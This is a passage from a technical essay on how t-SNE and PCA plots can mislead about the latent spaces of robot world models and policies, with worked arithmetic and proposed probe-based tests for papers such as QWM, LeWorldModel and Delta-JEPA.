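But the islands are weak evidence of what QWM learned. The ten body numbers identify the robot as well as a label would, and they enter the recurrent state at every step. The paper nevertheless stresses that the model received no robot-identity labels, and treats the clusters as having emerged without supervision. If μ is the body description and W the weights that multiply it, every state of robot A receives the offset Wμ_A and every state of robot B receives Wμ_B. Even random weights would produce such offsets, and robots with similar bodies would get similar ones. The ANYmals may therefore appear side by side just because their specifications are similar.

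Plotting an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the pattern comes from this. The paper also reports a version of QWM trained without the body description, which learned to stay upright but earned less reward. Separate clusters in that model's latent space would be much more informative, because it could only have distinguished the robots by how they moved.

### Speed gradients and lobes

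It is also reasonable to infer from the smooth speed gradients that neighbouring points have similar speeds. But QWM receives the robot's velocity as an input too, and it is trained to reconstruct its observations, so it would be surprising if the latent vector had lost this information. The right comparison is a t-SNE plot of the 58 input numbers, for the same reason that image encoders need a comparison with raw pixels.

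Each walk lasts 32 steps of 20 milliseconds, or 0.64 seconds, so each state has 31 other states close to it from the same walk. With a perplexity of 40, these could make up most of its neighbourhood. Several robots' islands have multiple lobes, which the paper attributes to different gaits, such as slow walking and fast trotting, but the lobes could also be groups of walks that happened to start in similar ways. Colouring the points by walk, and then by measured gait, would distinguish these explanations.

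The paper goes further and concludes that QWM does not store speed and body type in the same latent directions. A t-SNE plot can't support this, because it has no directions that correspond to latent ones. A model that stores speed along a single direction for all eight robots and a model that uses a different direction for each robot could both produce eight islands with a smooth speed gradient in each, since rotating an isolated island hardly changes the t-SNE cost. Researchers could tell the two models apart by training a linear probe to predict speed on seven robots and testing it on the eighth. If the probe worked on the eighth, the direction would be shared.

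### Does nearness explain transfer?

QWM's main achievement is controlling a robot it has never trained on. For each test, the researchers trained a new model on seven robots and gave it only the body description of the eighth. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* says that nearness in latent space "directly explains" this success, because the model places the new robot near similar ones and interpolates between them.

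This is the weakest of the readings. The plotted states come from the policy running on all eight robots. The paper's default model was trained on all eight, and the transfer tests used separate models, so the plot doesn't show where an unseen robot's states would fall. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable, so two adjacent clusters may not be close in the latent space.

In the paper's PCA plot, the ANYmals overlap, the small Unitree robots and Spot form a band, and B2 sits alone in a corner. A PCA projection can shrink distances but never lengthen them, so B2 is also separate from the others in the full latent space. The overlap of the ANYmals is much weaker evidence that they are close, because the first two components explain only 7.9% of the variance. For the same reason, the plot can't establish that B2 is further from the ANYmals than they are from one another.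 Testing that requires comparing the distances between the robots' mean latent vectors in the full space with the spread within each robot.

If nearness explained the results, B2 should transfer worst. The table compares QWM with a policy that received the same body description but had no world model. Each percentage is a share of the reward earned by a specialist policy trained on that robot.

| Unseen robot | Place in the PCA plot | QWM | Policy without a world model |
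|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | In the band of small robots | 89% | 58% |
| ANYmal-D | Overlaps the other ANYmals | 83% | 46% |
| B2 | Isolated | 89% | below 0% |

QWM did as well on B2 as on Go1. Its results don't follow the pattern that the explanation predicts, although three robots are too few to rule out an effect of distance, and B2's rewards varied a lot between runs. The policy without a world model does follow the pattern, since it did worst on the most unusual robot. The paper suggests that QWM extrapolates mildly in B2's mass and motor strength and interpolates in its other features. That may be right, but it differs from the explanation that B2 lands near a similar robot.

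A better test would use dozens of simulated robots with varied limbs and masses. The researchers would hold out each robot in turn, measure how far its latent vectors lie from those of the nearest training robot in the full latent space, and check whether that distance predicts QWM's errors.

The paper does include an intervention on the body description, which adds random errors of up to 20% to each feature. These errors cut QWM's episode length to between 71% and 82% of normal, depending on the robot, so QWM uses the description. The policy without a world model depends on it far more heavily, and its episode length fell to about a third of normal on the ANYmal-D and Go1.

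### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how much the gaps between such islands can exaggerate the separation in the data. This follows from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves t-SNE's output unchanged.

The proof takes a few lines. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between latent vectors i and j, and add c to every squared distance. The probability that t-SNE assigns to j as a neighbour of i becomes

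exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + c) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + c) / 2σᵢ²)

Every exponential in the numerator and denominator now contains the factor exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels and leaves the original probability. This holds for every width σᵢ, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value. The two data sets therefore have the same cost function, and the same random start leads to the same plot.

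Data with these larger distances always exist. One way to make them is to give each point its own new coordinate, equal to √(c/2) for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds c/2 + c/2 = c to their squared distance.

For example, suppose we have ten latent vectors from each of two robots, with a distance of 1 between vectors from the same robot and 3 between vectors from different robots. With σ = 1, the weights for any one vector are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 for each of the nine others from its robot and exp(−4.5) = 0.011 for each of the ten from the other robot. Vectors from the same robot therefore get 98% of the probability. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 = 10.05 and √109 = 10.44, but the share stays at 98% because every weight shrinks by the same factor, exp(−50).

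The silhouette score measures how much this changes the data. For each point, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and b is the mean distance to the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when there is no separation. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but the t-SNE plot stays the same.

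PCA does show the difference. The first component, which separates the two robots, explains 82% of the variance in the original vectors but only 9% after the constant is added, because the constant adds equal variance in every direction. This is another reason to report the explained variance beside a plot.

t-SNE also ignores overall scale, since doubling every distance just doubles every σᵢ. Shrinking the data and then adding a constant can therefore make any data set as close to equidistant as one likes, without changing its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues did this to a real set of 2,638 blood cells. The "impostor" had a nearly identical plot but much weaker clusters. Reducing the data with PCA first, as Zahavy and colleagues did, breaks the exact invariance. In tests on two simulated clusters, however, data with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

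### A low silhouette score in the quadruped model

The same arithmetic matters for the QWM paper's claim that h carries the robot's identity and z is almost free of it. In a PCA plot, the z vectors of all eight robots form one mixed cloud. Their silhouette score by robot is 0.033, and differences between robots account for 9.8% of their variance. The paper says the silhouette score for h is substantially higher but doesn't give the number.

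z can encode the robot's identity even when the silhouette score is low. Suppose one of its 32 variables always has a different value for each robot, and any two states, from the same robot or not, differ in 20 of the other 31. The vector marks each variable's value with a single 1, so every difference adds 2 to the squared distance. The squared distance is then 40 for two states of the same robot and 42 for states of two different robots. The silhouette score is 1 − √(40/42) = 0.024, and differences between robots make up 4.2% of the variance. Both figures are lower than the reported ones, yet a probe could identify the robot every time.

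Because of this invariance, t-SNE would treat those squared distances of 40 and 42 as if they were 0 and 2. A t-SNE plot could therefore show eight tight clusters for vectors that look like a single cloud under PCA.

The reported 9.8% is a sign that z reflects the robot's identity. If z were unrelated to the robot, and each of the 1,024 walks counted as one sample, differences between the eight robots would account for about 7/1,023, or 0.7%, of the variance. Some of the excess may come from differences in how the robots move, but those differences are also information about the robot. The paper calls this analysis "probing", but the analysis used no trained probe. A linear classifier that predicts the robot from z, tested on new walks, would show whether z encodes the robot's identity.

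### Small changes and distant outliers

Because t-SNE can produce any of its possible maps from nearly equidistant impostor data, two data sets whose distances differ only slightly can give completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than about 1%, and obtained a range of unrelated maps.

Points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equidistant, so this is a practical concern. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, but the PCA plot hardly changed. If each coordinate has unit variance, two points in a cluster are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from its cluster's centre. If the clusters are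 fairly close together, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most others, and t-SNE assigns it a large share of their neighbour probabilities. A robot's default pose could have the same effect if its latent vector lay near the mean.

t-SNE treats outliers in the opposite way and pulls them in. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They proved that for large data sets this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in any finished t-SNE map, however remote the point really is. In practice they seldom saw more than 0.2.

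This happens because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even when its nearest neighbour is very far away, so minimising the cost function pulls an outlier close to other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. The distance to the nearest training states in the full latent space is therefore a better guide than distance in a t-SNE plot to whether a robot has entered a state unlike anything in its training data.

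### What t-SNE still gets right

Despite these theorems, a cluster in a t-SNE plot can reflect a real cluster in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) had already proved that clusters that are far enough apart in the data appear as separate clusters in the plot. The converse doesn't hold, because data with weak clusters can also produce a clustered plot.

Weak clusters may also be real. Adding a constant to all squared distances keeps them in the same order, so every point in the impostor data keeps the same nearest neighbours, and a KNN-MSE score would not change. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE's invariance to this constant can be useful, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. For example, 5,000 coordinates of independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 add about 100, give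 or take 2. t-SNE largely removes this noise and shows the groups underneath.

Whether that counts as exaggeration depends on the question. A probe can tell two robots apart by a small but consistent difference, and t-SNE can help a researcher notice that difference. The plot is misleading when someone reads the width of the gap as a distance, as in the explanation of QWM's transfer.

Biologists have had a similar argument. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that t-SNE and a related method, UMAP, are unreliable for exploring data. They measured large distortions in plots of single-cell data, including misplaced neighbours and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024) that this conclusion rested on inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that the plots don't preserve distances, but found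 that they carry useful information about neighbourhoods and cell types. The two sides mostly agree about the distances and disagree about whether the plots are still useful. For a robot's latent space, they can help a researcher find patterns to measure in the full space.

### A microrobot whose action points at its goal

A t-SNE plot can show the neighbourhoods correctly and still mislead readers about which quantity causes them. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer magnetic microrobots through channels shaped like blood vessels. The policy receives 77 numbers: the positions of the robot and its target, 36 points on the surrounding walls, and the policy's previous action. It outputs one angle, the direction to move.

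Sun and colleagues ran t-SNE on the 16 features of the policy's last hidden layer and labelled each point by which of four ranges the output angle fell in. The points grouped clearly by label. They describe this as consistent with the features capturing "action-relevant information", such as the direction of the goal and the shape of the nearby walls.

It is consistent with that, but the network's design makes some grouping by action likely whatever else the features contain. The last layer computes the angle as w · h + b, where h holds the 16 features. If two states have outputs a₁ and a₂, then

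‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≥ |a₁ − a₂| / ‖w‖

so states with very different outputs can't have the same features. The maze agent's action scores had the same effect on its hidden state.

One of the four labels covers angles from 135° to 180° and from −180° to −135°, which are neighbouring directions in the channel but lie at opposite ends of the output range. If the features mainly reflect the output number, states with this label should split into two groups that are further apart than either is from the states with outputs near zero. If the features mainly reflect physical direction, the two groups should be closer together. Sun and colleagues observed that the robot sometimes turned a full circle on the spot, which they attribute to the jump between −180° and 180°.

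Goal direction is hard to separate from action because the best action is to move straight towards the goal unless a wall forces a detour. Suppose the goal's bearing is spread evenly between −90° and 90°, and detours change the action by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 15°. The bearing has a variance of 180²/12 = 2,700, and the detours add 225. A linear probe given only the action would then predict the goal's bearing with an R² of 2,700/2,925 = 0.92. A high score for goal direction could therefore come from features that encode only the next action.

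The previous action is another confound. It is one of the inputs, and consecutive actions tend to be similar because the reward penalises large changes of direction. If the network passed the previous action through to its last layer, the activations there would also group by action.

The policy clearly uses the target's position somewhere, because the microrobot reached its target in every real-world trial (15 on each of six routes) and no other input could have provided that position. It is unclear whether the last layer still encodes the direction of the goal after the network has computed which way to move.

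Sun and colleagues' cross-shaped test channel could be used to test whether the features encode goal direction or only the next move. A robot in the left arm has to move right whether its target is in the upper, lower or right arm, so the action is nearly the same in all three cases, but the bearing of the goal differs by up to 90°. A probe trained only on states from the left arm, with matching positions and previous actions, should distinguish the three targets if the features encode goal direction, and should do no better than chance if they encode only the next move.

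## LeWorldModel on a pushing task: a t-SNE map beside measured readouts

The microrobot's t-SNE plot did not establish what the policy's features encoded. Readers can compare the t-SNE map for LeWorldModel, a world model from March 2026, with probe scores for the same encoder.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards or true positions. The encoder is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into patches and combines information from all of them. It outputs a latent vector of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the recent latent vectors and actions and predicts the next latent vector. The training loss is

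L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted vector, zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next image, and Z is a batch of latent vectors. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make the first term zero. The second term prevents this by projecting the batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalising each projection for departing from a standard normal distribution. (It also tends to equalise the variance in all directions, which leaves PCA little to pick out.) Neither term refers to an object's position, so the encoder can store whatever is predictable and varied enough.

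To plan, LeWorldModel encodes an image of the goal and tries out 300 action sequences at a time in the predictor. It keeps the sequences whose final latent vectors are closest to the goal's in straight-line distance, and samples new ones around them. This distance is the only measure of progress, so a quantity that barely changes it has little effect on the plan, even if a probe can recover that quantity perfectly.

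### A map of states that already form a grid

In Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. For their t-SNE figure, Maes and colleagues moved the agent and the block around the plane to make a grid of states, and encoded an image of each one. They write that the map suggests the latent space preserves "neighborhood relationships and relative positions".

The map is reasonable evidence about neighbourhoods but much weaker evidence about relative positions. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a grid, which makes an orderly map likely. t-SNE can lay them out in order whenever adjacent states have similar latent vectors, even if the encoder badly distorts longer distances.

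Raw pixels can pass the same test, because the distances between images are enough for t-SNE to identify adjacent positions. Suppose the agent is a white square 16 pixels wide on a black background, and its possible positions form a 20-by-20 grid with 8-pixel spacing. One horizontal or vertical step changes 2 × 16 × 8 = 256 pixels, and one diagonal step changes 384. Any move of two or more steps along either axis changes 512, because the old and new squares no longer overlap. With pixel values of 0 and 1, these counts are also the squared distances between the images. t-SNE gives the four adjacent grid positions about 97% of an interior point's neighbour probability at a perplexity of 5, and about 68% at a perplexity of 30.

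If the grid spacing were wider than the agent, all these images would be equally far apart in pixel space, and t-SNE on the pixels would show no grid. An orderly map of the latent vectors would then be much stronger evidence about the encoder. The strength of the evidence from the Push-T map therefore depends on the grid spacing and on what the same plot looks like for pixels.

The caption also doesn't mention whether the block's angle varied. If the angle was the same in every image, an encoder that discarded it could have produced the same map. The caption doesn't specify whether the agent and the block moved together, either. If they did, the distance between them never changed, and the map can't show whether the encoder tracks the agent, the block or both. If they moved independently, the states form a four-dimensional grid, which a two-dimensional map can't show without separating some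 neighboring states or placing some distant ones together.

### What the probes found

Maes and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes on the frozen latent vectors. They compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, which also trains its encoder from pixels but uses more loss terms, and with DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. In the second task covered here, OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube in three dimensions. Each cell gives the correlation between predicted and true values for the linear probe, then for the MLP.

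| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: agent location | 0.974, 0.998 | 0.955, 0.993 | 0.977, 0.999 |
| Push-T: block location | 0.986, 0.999 | 0.938, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902, 0.990 | 0.745, 0.972 | 0.979, 0.995 |
| Cube: block position | 0.997, 0.999 | 0.985, 0.999 | 0.991, 0.998 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124, 0.213 | 0.056, 0.117 | 0.828, 0.917 |
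| Cube: block yaw | 0.062, 0.164 | 0.061, 0.106 | 0.176, 0.304 |
| Cube: joint velocity | 0.095, 0.386 | 0.115, 0.536 | 0.763, 0.852 |

On Push-T, the linear probe does worst on the block's angle, which the t-SNE map's caption doesn't mention. The MLP recovers the angle well, so the encoder preserves it but encodes it nonlinearly. On the cube task, LeWorldModel has the best linear score for the cube's position, but its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) is almost unreadable. A t-SNE map made by moving the cube around the table would not have revealed this problem.

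The cube's yaw result needs some care because a cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn, so an image determines its yaw only up to a multiple of 90°. If the yaw is also spread evenly over the full circle, the best possible prediction of the raw angle would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the true angle. Using sin 4θ and cos 4θ as the probe's targets would remove this ambiguity. The cube's symmetry doesn't explain the low score for the gripper's yaw, since DINO-WM's encoder captures that quantity on the same task.

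DINO-WM's probes predict joint velocity fairly well, even though a single sharp image doesn't show how fast an arm is moving. A scripted policy collected the data, so the arm probably moves at similar speeds whenever it is in similar postures, which lets a probe infer velocity from posture. The probes' velocity score might well drop on data from an arm that moved differently.

Correlation also misses errors of scale and offset. For a target with unit variance, a well-fitted linear probe has a mean squared error of 1 − r². For LeWorldModel's block angle, this formula gives 1 − 0.902² = 0.186, and the reported error is 0.187. The Push-T errors of LeWorldModel and PLDM all match the formula to within 0.002, so the targets almost certainly had unit variance. DINO-WM's correlation of 0.977 for the agent's location implies an error of 0.045, but the reported error is 1.888, which is worse than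 always guessing the mean. The linear probe's predictions rise and fall with the true location but have the wrong scale or offset. The MLP probe's error is only 0.003.

The model with better readouts did not always plan better. DINO-WM had the higher linear correlation for all three Push-T quantities, but it reached the goal in 92% of trials, compared with 96% for LeWorldModel. On the simpler Two-Room navigation task, LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM even though their probe scores were equally good.

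### Pixels, untrained encoders and control tasks

Maes and colleagues don't report the perplexity or random seed for their map, and they include no comparison with pixels or an untrained encoder. An untrained network usually gives similar images similar vectors, so it can produce an orderly map and respectable probe scores. Training therefore explains only the difference between the trained and untrained encoders' results.

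An untrained encoder can also serve as a baseline for control. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained agents to handle new reward functions without further learning. In one environment, the agent steers a point mass to one of four corners. The average return over the four corners was 183 with 512 features from an untrained encoder and 671 with features from their trained encoder. Training made the features far more useful, which plots of the features before and after training could not have established.

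Training can also make a representation worse in some respects. When Jajoo and colleagues trained an encoder only to predict its own future outputs, the latent vectors of different states pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. Adding one large constant vector to every latent vector would have this effect, and neither PCA nor t-SNE would show it, because a shared offset affects neither method.

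A simple summary of the raw input is another useful baseline. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, built world models that receive 10,000 three-dimensional points from a simulated laser scanner instead of an image. One model uses features from a large pretrained network, and a matched version replaces them with 25 basic statistics for each small block of space, such as the number of points and their average position. On Push-T, the version with basic statistics reached the goal in 55.8% of trials, and the version with pretrained features in 46.6%. The pretrained features helped on Two-Room and the cube task, and without the baseline it would have been easy to credit them with the Push-T result too.

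Shuffling the labels tests the scoring procedure. If a researcher gives each image the true position from some other image, no probe should do better than chance on new data. If one does, there is probably a leak between the training and test sets. For robot video, swapping the labels of whole episodes is better than swapping those of single images, for the reasons given in the section on the maze agent.

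But shuffling can't show whether an MLP probe reads a quantity from the representation or learns to compute it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for this purpose in 2019, in research on language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could predict the labels only by memorising them, so a high score was a sign of a powerful probe. They subtracted this score from the score on the real task and called the difference selectivity. They found that linear probes were much more selective than MLPs.

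A version for Push-T could divide the table into 100 squares and assign a random number to each. The probe would predict the number for the agent's square from the latent vectors of new images. These numbers are predictable, unlike shuffled labels, because every image with the agent in the same square has the same number. Suppose an MLP scored 0.95 on this task and 0.998 on the agent's true location. The latent vectors would distinguish the agent's positions, but the MLP's high score would be little evidence of how those vectors are arranged, because the MLP could learn almost any function of position.

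The researcher should repeat the t-SNE map with several random seeds and at several perplexities, such as 5, 30 and 100, and retrain the encoder from a few different starting weights. Beside the plots, the researcher can report, for each state, the share of its eight nearest neighbours in the full latent space that are also adjacent to it on the grid. This calculation doesn't require t-SNE, and it also works for pixels and the untrained encoder.

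### Near pairs and far pairs

Counting neighbours does not test the longer distances. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports separate measurements of near and far distances beside its t-SNE panels.

An encoder trained on random walks through a maze learned to distinguish real pairs of observations, taken a fixed number of steps apart, from pairs matched at random. This number of steps, the horizon, is also an input to the encoder, so each position has a different latent vector at each horizon. Distances between latent vectors were then compared with the shortest walking distances through the maze using Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. It is 1 when a longer walking distance always means a longer latent distance.

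| Horizon (steps) | Pairs up to 8 steps apart | Pairs further apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At the shortest horizon, latent distance ranks nearby pairs almost perfectly but is useless for ranking more distant pairs. When training uses a horizon of one step, neither two positions 20 steps apart nor two positions 80 steps apart can be a real pair, so nothing in the loss pushes the second pair further apart than the first. Similarly, in the pixel example with the white square, the distance between two images stops growing once the squares no longer overlap.

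t-SNE depends mostly on near pairs, so it can't reveal this failure. Kong and colleagues fitted each panel separately and rotated or reflected it to match the maze . Their three-dimensional versions, made with one perplexity and one seed, revealed connections at the shortest horizon that the flat map had obscured.

A planner like LeWorldModel's needs the latent distance to fall as it approaches the goal, so distances between far-apart states matter. In the Push-T tests, the goal was only 25 time steps away, so accurate distances between nearby states may have been enough. When Kong and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on images from random exploration of their mazes, it reached none of the goals. Inaccurate distances between far-apart states could explain this, as could errors in the predictor.

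Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, calculated a similar rank correlation for LeWorldModel without separating near pairs from far ones. On Push-T, the correlation between latent distance and the difference between the objects' true states was only 0.138. This is hard to reconcile with a latent space that preserves relative positions in general, though their test states were not confined to a regular grid.

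Latent distance can correlate weakly with physical distance even when probe scores are excellent. Suppose the 192 latent coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and two of them store the agent's x and y exactly. A linear probe then has an R² of 1. But the squared distance between two latent vectors is a sum of 192 equally variable terms, only two of which concern the agent, so its correlation with the agent's squared displacement is √(2/192) ≈ 0.10. The distance the planner measures therefore depends mostly on the other 190 coordinates.

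Zhu and colleagues found a more serious failure in a game where the planner must steer one ball to a target without hitting another that bounces on its own. Latent distance in LeWorldModel had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the free ball's position and −0.0008 with the controlled ball's. If the controlled ball's position had taken up two typical coordinates of the model's 128, the correlation would have been about 0.12, so the position either accounted for less of the variance than that or was not encoded at all. The planner succeeded in 1.1% of trials. The regulariser kept the latent vectors varied, as intended, but they varied mostly with the free ball.

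Zhu and colleagues fixed this by training a small extra network to predict sines and cosines of the objects' bounding-box coordinates from the latent vector. The correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43, and planning success rose to 92.4%. A higher correlation is expected after training on the true positions, so the planning result is better evidence that the change mattered.

They also describe LeWorldModel's latent space as collapsed on the cube task, where the rank correlation was 0.020, but it is more likely that the cube's position made up a small part of the total distance. A planner can't choose between actions if every state has the same latent vector, and this one succeeded in 66.4% of trials. Maes and colleagues had also found a linear correlation of 0.997 for the cube's position in their own version of the model.

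### How later models changed the readouts

Several research groups have modified LeWorldModel and repeated its probes. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies the Gaussian regulariser to small groups of random directions instead of the whole latent space. On Push-T, the linear probe's correlations for the agent's and block's locations each rose by 0.002, while its correlation for the block's angle fell from 0.902 to 0.884. The MLP probe's scores for the angle were almost identical. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dividing the space breaks up the angle's layout. This is plausible, but the differences are small and the probe table gives no spread across seeds.

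In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the Gaussian regulariser and instead train the model to recover the actions from the difference between two latent vectors, which is impossible if all the vectors are the same. To illustrate this, they plot the first two principal components of 2,000 Push-T latent vectors after 1, 4, 7 and 10 passes through the training data. The points spread out during training. But multiplying every latent vector by ten would also spread the points out without adding any information, so the plots need a probe score beside them.

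Zhang and colleagues did run probes, and retrained LeWorldModel and PLDM for comparison. Their linear correlations differ sharply from the original ones.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel: Maes | LeWorldModel: Zhang | PLDM: Maes | PLDM: Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.998 | 0.745 | 0.998 |
| Cube: block position | 0.997 | 0.765 | 0.985 | 0.860 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124 | −0.037 | 0.056 | 0.791 |
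| Cube: block yaw | 0.062 | −0.294 | 0.061 | 0.742 |

These gaps are much larger than most of the differences between methods within either paper. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 and tested the probes on separate trajectories. The two versions of PLDM may also differ in their losses. Maes and colleagues set the weight of PLDM's inverse model to zero after a search, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the official settings and describe the inverse model as part of the method. An inverse model could help the representation encode yaw if the recorded actions turn the gripper. But this can't fully explain the gaps, because Delta-JEPA also learns to recover actions and scored −0.074 for gripper yaw.

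PLDM's score of 0.742 for block yaw also suggests that the cube's symmetry was not the main obstacle, at least in this sample. LeWorldModel scored −0.294, with a mean squared error of 2.927, almost three times the error of guessing the mean. Its probe had evidently fitted chance patterns in the training trajectories. A cube keeps the same yaw until the arm touches it, so 20,000 images may contain far fewer than 20,000 independent examples of yaw.

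Zhang and colleagues added a probe that predicts the change in a physical quantity from the change in the latent vector over one step. This directly tests whether the latent space has a simple layout, and it is harder to pass than an ordinary probe test because an error that is small relative to the whole table may be large relative to one step. On Two-Room, LeWorldModel's linear correlation was 0.950 for the agent's position but 0.765 for its change. Delta-JEPA scored 0.998 and 0.992, respectively.

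On Push-T, Delta-JEPA gave a better readout of the agent than the retrained LeWorldModel but a worse readout of the block, scoring 0.929 for block location against 0.979. This fits the earlier finding that inverse losses favour what the robot controls directly. Delta-JEPA still planned better, with a success rate of 89% against 85%.

The laser-scanner models show a similar difference in the block's angle. Oberweger and colleagues trained one version with LeWorldModel's loss and one with Delta-JEPA's, using the same network, and tested the probes on separate episodes. A linear probe predicted the angle with an R² of 0.89 for the LeWorldModel version and 0.66 for the Delta-JEPA version, while MLP probes reached 0.99 and 0.96. The LeWorldModel version succeeded in 83.6% of Push-T trials and the Delta-JEPA version in 70.8%. The planner compares latent vectors by straight-line distance, so a curved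 layout may hurt planning even if an MLP can still recover the angle from it. Two models are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the linear scores matched the planning results better than the MLP scores did.

Both versions were also trained on 1,999 recordings of a real robot arm, with probe errors reported in physical units. From a single scan in a new recording, an MLP probe on the Delta-JEPA version estimated the gripper's position to within 2.1 cm and its orientation to within 7.9°. With LeWorldModel's loss, the position error was 5.5 cm and the probe could barely recover the orientation. An engineer can compare an error of 2.1 cm with the width of the object the gripper has to pick up, but can't make that comparison with a correlation of 0.99 or a tidy t-SNE map.

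## Whitened latent spaces: why principal axes and single coordinates lose meaning

SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWorldModel, pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Data are white when every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates correlate, so the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. PCA cannot single out principal axes in a white latent space because every direction has the same variance, and the correlation between a physical quantity and any single coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Linear probes still work because they can combine all the coordinates.

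### PCA without preferred axes

The covariance matrix of a white space is the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and could equally well be a principal component. In a white space with 192 dimensions, the size of LeWorldModel's latent space, each component explains 1/192 of the variance, and any two together explain about 1%.

In the five-image toy encoder from the first section, the lamp explained 80% of the variance and the target 20%. Dividing each component's scores by their standard deviation whitens the data. The lamp and the target then explain 50% each, and any other pair of perpendicular axes fits the data equally well.

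Software still returns a first component, because the variances in a finite sample differ by chance. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) notes that even a standard Gaussian sample has unequal eigenvalues. For n independent vectors in d dimensions, these eigenvalues fall roughly between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 2,000 images and 192 dimensions, the range is 0.48 to 1.72, so the explained variances decline steadily from about 0.9% to 0.25% even though no direction is special.

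The first component of such a sample points in a random direction. Two random unit vectors in 192 dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√192 ≈ 0.07, so the first component from another 2,000 images would be nearly unrelated to this one. If the agent's x-position lies along one direction of the latent space, its correlation with the first component on new images would also typically be about 0.07. An easy check is to fit PCA separately to two halves of the episodes. If the leading components don't match, a plot of them mostly reflects sampling noise.

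### How white trained encoders are

One measure of whiteness is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals d when all d eigenvalues are the same and 1 when only one is above zero. For n vectors sampled from a white space, sampling noise lowers the ratio to about d/(1 + d/n), which is about 51 for 256 vectors in 64 dimensions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tracked the ratio while training encoders with LeJEPA, the image-training method that introduced SIGReg. The ratio stayed far below d throughout training, and they conclude that the latent vectors are not white.

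Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, found a much whiter space in an image network trained with LeJEPA. The participation ratio of its 64 final outputs was about 58, or 91% of the maximum. For the 768 outputs of the network's main body, which feed the last few layers, it was about 61, or only 8% of the maximum. PCA could therefore find strong preferred axes in the main body's outputs and almost none in the final outputs, so a plot's caption should state which layer it uses.

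SIGReg enforces its target weakly because it compares one-dimensional projections of a small batch with a Gaussian. Suppose an encoder uses r of its d dimensions equally and leaves the rest empty. Das and Chaudhari calculate that the spread of the projected data then varies between random directions, with a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). Sampling noise in a batch of n images contributes about 2/n. With 48 of 192 dimensions empty and a batch of 256, these values are 0.003 and 0.008, so SIGReg can hardly detect the empty dimensions. Using a larger batch makes them easier to detect, but using more projections does not.

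A low SIGReg loss is therefore poor evidence of whiteness. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) reports two training runs with similarly low losses but effective ranks of 138.0 and 131.0. (Effective rank is another count of the dimensions in use, based on the entropy of the eigenvalues.)

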